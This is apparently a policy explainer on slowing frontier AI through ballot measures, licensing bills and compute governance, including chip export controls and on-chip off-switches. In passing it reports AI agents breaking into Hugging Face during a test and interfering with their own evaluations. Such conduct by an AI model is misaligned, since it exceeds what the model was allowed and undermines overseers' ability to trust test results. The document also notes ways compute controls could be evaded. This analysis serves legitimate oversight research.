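A limit of 25 megawatts would exclude the sites where companies train frontier models. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was planned at 1.2 gigawatts, 48 times as much. If enough places adopted such limits, developers would run short of computing power.

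So far the industry has kept building. American data-centre capacity under construction rose by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, cited in The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). The November votes will have little effect on projects already under way. Those with permits are likely to go ahead largely as planned, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that state law often protects approvals developers already hold, and adds that existing data centres may become more valuable because they will face fewer new competitors.

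Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects over about three months in spring 2025. Such totals overstate the loss of computing power, because a delayed project may open later or in another county, and some announced projects would never have been built anyway. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained in August 2026 of an "unacceptable number of speculative proposals".

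The new governors could have a larger effect. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada, which together hold 37% of planned American capacity by The National's calculation. In the extreme case, all of that capacity disappears, nothing replaces it, and the industry has 37% less computing power than it otherwise would. The industry would then reach any given level about eight months late if computing power would otherwise have doubled every year, or about five months late if it would have tripled.

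The real delay from those five states would probably be shorter, because existing data centres would be unaffected and much of the construction would move elsewhere. Morgan Stanley's analysts, quoted by the Associated Press, expect new state rules to "split the country" into areas open to data centres and areas that are not. Developers could also go abroad, although Trump threatened after the election to penalise American companies that did. A longer delay would require a national rule or many more states acting together.

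Electricity limits growth even without political opposition. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated, also in 2024, that power and chip supplies would still allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, roughly 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

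Even a real shortage of computing capacity might not slow frontier development first. Companies use the same chips to serve customers and to train models, so a developer with too few could raise its prices, ration access and keep its research going. The public would then get less AI while the best models improved almost as fast as before. Local voters can make data centres scarcer or more expensive, but they have no say in how companies use existing ones.

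### Money on the other side

Companies began to spend heavily on politics well before the midterms. In lobbying disclosures required by federal law, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Meta, which also lobbies on many issues besides AI, reported about $26 million for 2025.

Election spending was far larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposed state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safety rules.

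Elon Musk spent the most. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that he contributed $474 million, the largest sum any individual has given in a single election. The money went to Republicans and conservative groups as well as to pro-AI candidates, so not all of it counts as spending on AI policy. In September, Musk had also endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

Capital B also repeats an estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 on the ballot measures. The estimate comes from Data Center Resistance, a campaign group with an interest in showing a large gap. Critics of data centres had money to spend outside the ballot measures. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Associated Press reports that Democrats outspent Republicans on these advertisements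 by more than three to one.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. One Republican senator from South Carolina received $4.5 million of AI industry money and lost to an opponent who made data centres part of her attack. *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose their seats had records that favoured faster AI adoption. This count is weak evidence of an AI backlash, because many Republicans were losing anyway and Newsweek does not compare the 13 with AI sceptics in equally vulnerable seats.

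Money can still shape policy without winning many elections. A legislator who expects a super PAC to spend millions against her may drop a bill before anybody votes on it, and that would not show up in election results. Lobbyists also press for changes to definitions, deadlines and exemptions, which few voters follow.

### Whose preferences predict policy?

The best-known evidence on whether voters' wishes reach policy comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy and checked whether the government had adopted each change within four years. They compared three possible influences: the views of people with median incomes, the views of people at the 90th percentile of income, and the positions of major interest groups.

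Gilens and Page found that the median citizen's views had almost no influence on policy once they accounted for affluent people and interest groups, although those views seemed to matter when considered alone. A policy change that a fifth of affluent people supported had an 18% chance of adoption, compared with 45% for one that four fifths of them supported.

Critics dispute how much this shows. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that middle-income and affluent majorities agreed on about nine in ten of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical method tends to underestimate the influence of ordinary citizens when the two groups' opinions are so similar. Gilens and Page replied that people have little power of their own if they get what they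 want only because richer people want it too. That is a fair point about democracy, but it does not refute the critics' numbers, and the data end in 2002.

Gilens and Page's study does not directly predict what will happen with AI policy, because business leaders are divided in the 2026 dispute. Amodei and Altman have asked for a slower pace, while Huang and the White House resist it. The study also has a less disputed finding that is more useful here. When about 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only 43% of the time. A similar majority, 80%, chose safety rules over speed in Gallup's survey. Many people and institutions can block American legislation, which frustrates majorities at every income level.

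In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found that policy in the fifty states matched majority opinion only about half the time, and more often on issues the public was paying attention to. Data centres fit that pattern. They are visible, residents can often petition for a vote, and developers usually need a permit. Before election day, David Crowley, now governor-elect of Wisconsin, dropped his opposition to a moratorium after his Republican opponent attacked him on the issue. The Associated Press reports that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported tighter rules on data centres.

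Training runs have none of these features, and few voters would know one was taking place. Britain's experience suggests that a government with fewer veto players may not respond to opinion either. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for Control AI, a group that campaigns for restrictions, 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. Labour still did not introduce the bill it had promised.

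## Would licensing let a government set the pace?

Residents can often block a data centre because its developer needs a permit to build. American law requires no permit to train a frontier model, use it internally or release it. A licensing law would require one, and how much it slowed AI would depend mostly on whether it covered training, internal use or only release.

### How a licence would work

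A full licensing regime for frontier models first has to define which models it covers. Most proposals use the amount of training compute, often combined with a test of the company's size, to exclude universities and small firms.

The company then files an application describing the planned model, the security around its weights and the tests the company will run. A training licence requires the application before the training run begins, while a release licence requires it only once the model is finished.

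Evaluators next test for particular dangers. They might measure how much the model helps a novice plan work with a pathogen, or let it attack a simulated computer network. They have to try many approaches, because a model that fails a task under one set of instructions may succeed under another.

The agency needs a legal standard for how much risk is acceptable. The law must also specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. A drug company that hears nothing from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot sell its drug. If an AI agency's silence counted as approval, an understaffed agency would end up approving most models.

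The agency can attach conditions to a licence, such as limiting the model to vetted customers, keeping certain safeguards on or keeping the weights private. The company then reports incidents and major changes, and inspectors check that it is meeting the conditions. If the model proves more dangerous than the tests suggested, the agency can withdraw the licence and the company must shut off access.

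### From Altman's testimony to the 2026 bills

On 16 May 2023, Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. That September, the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, provided that they tested models before release, managed the risks and reported incidents.

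Markus Anderljung and colleagues had made the fullest case for such rules that July in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that models spread quickly. They concluded that governments would need safety standards, reporting duties that let officials see what companies were doing, and a way to make companies comply. The strongest enforcement measure they considered was requiring a licence to release a model, and possibly to train one. They also warned that licensing could favour large companies and that the industry could capture its regulator.

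Altman later changed his mind. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". Hawley and Blumenthal persisted, introducing the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act that September. According to Congress Docket, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text at Congress.wiki forbids companies to release such a model unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. Companies would have to hand over information, but the clause does not require their models to pass the tests.

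In June 2026 the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each published a proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block one. Amodei explained that Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency because nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed the important ones. He now thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs.

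Experience in state legislatures suggests that such proposals may struggle to become law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed into law.

### What the proposals would let a government stop

| Proposal | Trigger | Stage | Who decides | Power to stop | Status, early December 2026 |
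|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Release | Department of Energy | No release without taking part in tests | Introduced 2025, not passed |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ operations, plus large revenue or research spending | Mainly release | An agency, possibly through a court | Fines, bans on further releases, limits on models in use | Company proposal |
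| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10²⁶ operations; an order also needs an imminent catastrophic risk | Training, internal use and release | Commerce secretary | Temporary suspension or restriction | In committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Advanced AI, superintelligence and its "precursors" | Development and release | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Pause, approval before release, permanent ban | Introduced September 2026, not passed |
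| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain catastrophic incidents | After an incident | Homeland security secretary | Shutdown order | Introduced July 2026, not passed |

Anthropic's framework is more cautious than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests. Anthropic (2026) recommends independent tests for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. But it offers several options for the power to block a model. In one version, the agency could block a model only if the developer had skipped required reports, the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or the risk assessment or evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not rely on its own assessment of the risk. This protects companies from arbitrary officials, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the evaluators.

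The FRONTIER Act would license the evaluators but not the models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty based on the developer's size. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model. Those with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. Only those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending need a licensed verifier. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, explains that the auditor checks that a company follows its own framework, while the verifier judges whether its safety practices are good enough.

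These size tests would miss a laboratory that raised $20 billion, trained frontier models for its own research and sold nothing. With no revenue, it would need neither an auditor nor a verifier, and it could pursue recursive self-improvement out of public view. Anthropic's framework would cover such a laboratory, because it applies to developers above the compute threshold with either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending.

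Another weakness of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is that the official in charge, an under secretary of commerce, could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less computing power, so over time the bill could miss models as capable as those it would cover today.

The bill also defines an acceptable model as one whose expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks too, but a drug's benefits and risks fall mostly on the people who take it. A very profitable AI model could pass the bill's test while exposing people who never use it to considerable risk.

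The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders is the strongest in the FRONTIER Act. These orders can stop training and internal use as well as release. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding, and each renewal requires a new finding. At a hearing, the secretary has to justify the order, so the company does not have to prove that its model is safe. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million for a single violation lasting 90 days. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, a wilful violator could also face ten years in prison, which may deter executives more than the fine.

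But these orders are a poor way to control the pace. Each requires a finding that a particular model threatens to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than that, so the secretary would have had to show that the model was likely to do much worse. He could not order all developers to wait merely because AI was advancing too quickly.

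The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a working way to suspend or shut down their systems, according to WLRN. That is a sensible precaution, but the government could order a shutdown only after something had gone badly wrong.

### A pause until the rules are ready

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would affect the pace directly. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then submit plans before development and need final approval before public release. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, proposes a "corporate death penalty"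 for companies.

The bill's reach would depend on how it defined superintelligence. The sponsors' first summary, from 3 September, counted a system as superintelligent if it matched human performance across a broad range of tasks. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the bill introduced on 23 September counts a system only if it exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. A system as good as a competent professional at most jobs would have been illegal under the first definition but might be legal under the second.

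The bill also bans "precursor" traits, which include the ability to deceive people and to help design biological weapons. Crowell & Moring adds the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secured systems. Models already do much of the coding at AI companies, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A strict regulator could therefore ban models already in use, while a lenient one could allow nearly everything.

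The pause has no fixed end date. A president who wanted it to last could leave the new department's posts empty, and one who wanted it over could have the department issue weak rules within weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and Trump could veto it if the next Congress passed it.

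Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the Sanders and Casar bill, plans a narrower one. According to Crowell & Moring, it would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. This would target the main reason AI development might speed up, but an official would still have to decide how much help from AI counts as self-improvement.

### A three-month review

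Whether a review slows AI development depends on the stage at which the government requires it. Suppose a company takes six months to produce each generation of models and starts the next as soon as it finishes the last. If the government requires a three-month review before each release, the company finishes models in months 6, 12 and 18, and the public gets them in months 9, 15 and 21. Each release comes three months later, but the models still improve by one generation every six months. The delay gives evaluators time to find dangers and software companies time to fix weaknesses.

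Now suppose the three-month review comes before each training run. A generation takes nine months instead of six, so the company produces four generations in three years instead of six. If each generation brings the same gain, the pace falls by a third. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every four months, each six-month generation would bring one and a half doublings. Six generations would multiply the horizon by 512, and four would multiply it by 64.

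This assumes that the company does nothing useful while it waits, but its staff would prepare data and test ideas on small models. If the extra time made each generation's gain 25% larger, the pace would fall by only a sixth, and at 50% larger it would not fall at all. The company might also do some of its normal preparation during the review. If two of the three months overlapped, a generation would take seven months and the pace would fall by about 14%. The example also assumes that every leading developer has to wait, that no review takes longer than three months, and that the company obeys.

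A fixed wait would matter more if AI systems sped up their own development. If a generation took one month to train, a three-month review would stretch the cycle to four months and cut the pace by three quarters. No company could complete more than four generations a year, however fast training became. A review before training could therefore limit an acceleration that nobody had predicted when Congress wrote the law.

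The law would also have to define what counts as a new training run. Companies improve finished models through further training, and the FRONTIER Act counts the computing power used for this towards its threshold. Without a similar rule, a company could keep upgrading an approved model without applying for another licence.

A review before internal use would let the company finish training a new model but not use it. If the company relied on each model to build the next one, the review would slow development about as much as a review before training. It would have less effect if older models could do the same work nearly as well.

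### Aircraft, medicines and reactors

Supporters of licensing often point to regulators that already approve dangerous products.

| American regulator | What it approves | Evidence | Usual time | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | Aircraft designs, factories and individual aircraft | Engineering analysis, ground and flight tests | 5 to 9 years for a new design | Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people |
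| Food and Drug Administration | Each drug for particular uses | Laboratory studies and trials on people | 6 to 10 months for the final review, after years of trials | Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Building and running each reactor | Safety analysis, inspections and hearings | About 4 years for the newest reactors in Georgia | Davis-Besse, a plant that ran with a badly corroded reactor lid |

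The FAA cannot employ enough experts to check every part of an aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's staff to do much of the checking. This arrangement failed with the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. During development, Boeing made the software more powerful and did not properly explain the change to the officials who decided how much training pilots needed. After the aircraft's second crash, in March 2019, the FAA grounded it for 20 months, though most other countries had acted first. AI companies know their models better than any agency does, so an AI regulator could easily repeat this failure.

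The FDA controls experiments as well as sales. A company must notify the agency before it first tests a drug on people, and can normally begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Trials then grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands. An AI agency could similarly control risky tests and then let a model reach more customers in stages. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which suggests that controlling tests may matter as much as approving releases. But Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation. If each generation of models took six months, an AI company would complete at least 14 generations in that time.

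The FDA has approved some drugs too readily and others too slowly. It approved Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2004 after a trial confirmed its danger to the heart. In the 1970s, American patients waited years for heart drugs that European doctors already prescribed. Deadlines have not solved this problem. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a legal deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. A short deadline for AI reviews could likewise hurry officials into approving models they did not understand.

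In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell ask whether the FDA's method would suit AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must experiment on a product and the government grants a licence partly on the results. They find that AI fits this system badly in several ways. Unlike a drug, a model changes when somebody retrains it or connects it to new tools. Drug trials can concentrate on the health of the people taking the drug, but AI evaluators do not know the full range of harms to test for. Harm from AI can also spread from one place to another, and many companies besides the original developer may contribute to it. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation, but they think governments should first learn from lighter forms of regulation and improve the tests.

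Nuclear regulation is the closest precedent for a licence to train AI models, because a company needs permission before it builds a reactor. But regulators can be reluctant to stop a plant once it is running. In late 2001, US regulators suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and drafted an order to close it by the end of the year. After the owner objected, they let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick.

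Unlike all these products, a frontier AI model can help build its successor before any customer has used it, which matters for the pace of development. Boeing does not use a new airliner to design the next one, so the government can protect passengers by controlling when the aircraft enters service.

These agencies slow technological progress as a side effect of the evidence they require, and Congress did not create them to control its pace. Likewise, an AI agency that required only safety tests would hardly change the pace if every model passed within a week. To set the pace deliberately, the agency would need the power to delay models that pass, perhaps until safety research had caught up, and Congress would have to grant that power clearly enough to satisfy the courts.

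### Private regulators under licence

An agency with too few experts could leave much of the work to private regulators. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the result it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to buy supervision from one of them. These regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. They could pay the salaries that experts expect and change their tests without waiting for a legislature.

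The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work similarly. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a testing plan. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. This rule gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. But the under secretary would have only 180 days to write the licensing rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also criticises how little the bill does to set up the office that would run the scheme.

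The main danger is that companies choose the most lenient verifier. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, with the evaluators paid from a common fund. Good evidence for this approach comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and whose readings other inspectors sometimes checked. These auditors reported pollution far more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

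Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, each very large developer would hire its own verifier. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic already pays one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A payment that large lends some support to Karpf's worry about companies paying their own inspectors.

A government can fairly easily count car crashes or measure smoke, but two years without an AI catastrophe is little evidence that a verifier is any good. Officials would therefore need enough skill to repeat some of the tests themselves, so private regulators reduce the need for state capacity without removing it.

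### What a licence could miss

Tests for dangerous capabilities are immature. Anthropic concedes that no mature system of independent evaluation exists yet, and the Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what OpenAI's plan would need does not exist yet either. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but failing the test does not prove that the model cannot do it. Models can also interfere with the test, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July.

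Supporters can reply that requiring evidence often improves it. In 1962, Congress first required drug companies to prove that their products worked, and modern clinical trials developed largely through the FDA's demands afterwards. This argument is persuasive over a decade or more, but less so for a technology that may change greatly in a year. Until tests of AI models improve, they will stop many harmless models if developers must prove safety, and let some dangerous ones through if officials must prove danger, as under the FRONTIER Act.

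A licence for release would also not cover internal use. Anthropic's framework requires developers to report on internal models that are substantially riskier than those they sell, but its remedies concern deployment. Extending the licence to internal use would close the gap, but a company may try out many versions of a model in a week, and inspectors could not spend three months reviewing each one. The agency would have to concentrate on large jumps in capability or on particular uses, such as giving a model control over AI research.

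Withdrawing a licence achieves very little once a model's weights are public, so a regulator has to decide beforehand whether to allow their publication. The FRONTIER Act takes a small step towards this by treating the release of weights as a change that may require a new risk assessment and public report. A stricter law could let a company sell access to a model while it waited for permission to publish the weights. Such a law could not stop somebody in another country from publishing a similar model, but it could prevent an American company from doing so first.

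This would harm security as well as science. The American Conservative reports that Hugging Face used an open model called GLM to analyse the July attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked that kind of work. A licensing agency would have to weigh the use of open models for defence against their use for attacks.

### Would licences protect the companies asking for them?

Large companies can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than small ones, so they may welcome rules that keep competitors out. European privacy law offers some evidence. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after the law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and the market became more concentrated, with Google gaining share.

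The current AI proposals partly meet this objection because their heaviest duties apply only to very large developers. The American Conservative notes that a size limit does not rule out a cartel. In the 1930s Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high, and he limited them to companies with at least 50 employees. Railways lobbied for published rates, which stopped members of their cartels from offering secret discounts. Amodei's plan to let outsiders check each company's promises could similarly help the leading companies make sure none of them broke an agreement to slow down.

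The article's strongest point is that AI companies have a financial motive to support a slowdown. They spend enormous sums on training because they fear that a rival will overtake them, and a slowdown that covered everyone would let them spend less without losing their position. This motive does not show that the risks are invented. A safety test alone would not bring them that benefit, so suspicion of their motives applies mainly to rules that slow every company down, which are the rules that would change the pace.

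Congress could design a training licence to reduce this advantage. It could require the three-month wait only for models expected to be more capable than any existing one. Companies that were further behind could then train without waiting and gain on the leaders. This would make the licence less attractive to the companies now asking for a slower pace, and the agency would have to watch more companies with models near the frontier.

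## Can a government control AI through computing power?

Requiring a licence to train frontier models would do little if the agency could not tell who was training them without one. Compute governance would let officials look for the chips used in training.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Officials can detect a large training run because it uses thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can withhold chips from a customer, whereas anybody can copy data, algorithms or a trained model. Inspectors can count chips and work out how many operations they can perform. The chips also come from very few firms. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the best AI chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds.

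A government could use control over computing power to see who is developing what, to give some projects more computing power than others, or to enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues listed changing the overall pace of progress as one option, though they disagreed among themselves about which options were desirable. They warned that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little computing power, but still advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone, because monitoring everyone's computers would threaten privacy.

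### From reports to caps

The mildest measure is a reporting requirement. Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, applied one to training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations and to clusters of chips that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size contains roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022. At 40% of its maximum speed, it would complete 10²⁶ operations in about a month. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the engineer Ansari (2026) points out that such rules rely on companies' own figures. The United States, Britain and the European Union have no independent way to verify them.

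Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could also check who owns each customer and what it wants the chips for, as banks do with their customers. Their billing records already show how many chips each customer uses. But a customer can split a job among several providers. Ansari cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, a 2022 language model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could have disguised the run as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Providers would have to share records to notice this, and their checks would not cover a company that uses its own data centres.

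A compute threshold places legal duties on developers who use more than a set number of operations to train a model. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Neither this threshold nor Biden's required developers to ask permission before training.

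Export controls are stronger because they let a government withhold the chips altogether. Location checks would then show whether exported chips had stayed where the buyer said they would. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply that quickly, the chip cannot be in mainland China. Ansari cites an estimate that a system with a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The system would not show who was using a chip.

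The strongest tool is a cap on the computing power used to train AI models. A government could enforce it with inspections and fines, or by requiring chips that stop working when they reach a limit.

### Which controls work now?

Ansari sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they were to practical use in April 2026. The table gives the main ones.

| Readiness | Outside the chip | Inside the chip |
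|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, electricity monitoring, inspections, export controls | None |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer checks, chip registers | Location checks by software; basic proof of which software a chip is running |
| Needs research and development | Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Counting operations, off-switches, remote disabling |
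| Speculative | Training runs that need several governments' digital keys | Limits on joining chips into large clusters |

Some of the parts for on-chip controls already exist. The H100 counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and a chip's owner can access them through its built-in software. The H100 can also run a program in a protected area and prove to an outsider which program it is. Cloud customers use this feature to keep their data private. At the time of Ansari's survey, the feature did not work for jobs spread over several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

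The most detailed design for an off-switch would put about 10,000 security circuits on each chip. Each circuit would block part of the chip unless a regulator kept renewing a digital licence. Together the circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but nobody had built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips contained them. A government that started in December 2026 would therefore have them in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

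The owners of these chips could also try to break the controls. A state with a specialised laboratory could alter a single chip, but altering thousands one by one would be far too expensive, so it would do better to corrupt the design or the factory. Ansari concludes that controls need not be unbreakable, as long as cheating costs companies more than complying does and tampering by a state leaves traces that inspectors can find.

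Location checks have progressed fastest. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that at the end of November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are for American government audits. An industry group that Nvidia belongs to had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. An independent check would be more reliable, because Nvidia loses a customer whenever it finds that one has broken the rules.

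### A pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these instruments into a "Compute Pause Button", which would temporarily stop anyone in the world from training a model with more than a certain amount of compute. One of its authors works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development.

Under this plan, governments would first agree on the largest permitted training run and on how many chips factories could make. A global register would record each advanced chip and its owner, and sellers would vet their buyers. The chips would count operations and stop at the limit, or need a licence that expires. In one licensing scheme Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal speed. Auditors would then compare sales records and computing logs to find cheating. Al Ramiah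 and colleagues compare this to income tax, where employers withhold the money in advance and officials check the accounts later.

They prefer to base the limit on compute rather than on dangerous capabilities because nobody can write a test for a danger nobody has thought of. They would still use broad capability tests to adjust the limit. If a new model matched the best earlier one with less compute, an expert panel could lower the limit accordingly.

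Hardware that automatically stops a training run does not exist yet, and the chips already in data centres were not built to do this. A pause in the next few years would have to rely on orders to companies and on inspectors at large sites. A government could do this within its own borders if it had the legal power, but a worldwide pause would need international inspection. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that both the technology and the political will are lacking.

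### What the American chip controls show

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, which makes its record the best evidence of how well a democracy can enforce compute governance. These controls are meant to slow Chinese developers and put no limit on American ones. They are harder to enforce than a domestic cap because dealers can move chips through many countries, though they are politically easier because Democrats and Republicans both want to restrict China.

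Even so, the controls have loosened and tightened with the president's priorities. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, the Trump administration agreed to let it sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) describes the terms, which included a third-party review and a limit linked to US sales. Trump also tied his approval to a 25% fee.

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, could buy 150,000. If Tencent connected them all and ran them at 40% of their maximum speed, the chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks.

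Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but in November The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) noted that it was unclear how many chips had eventually gone there. The approvals are therefore weak evidence of how much computing power China gained, but they show that a government with ample legal power to withhold chips may choose not to use it. The public learned the figures only because Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export-control law to publish normally confidential licensing records.

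In 2025 the Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China without permission within three months, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. Nvidia said it had no evidence of diversion. Chinese dealers charged about $489,000 for a chip rack the size of a large suitcase, roughly 50% above the American price. The controls made chips more expensive but did not keep them out. That premium may deter a small company, but a developer racing to build the most advanced AI may gladly pay it.

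Enforcement was also slow. In 2024, American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. They suspected it of diverting chips to China, which it denies. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that in May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. The department did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which bars a company from buying controlled technology without a licence, until 23 November 2026.

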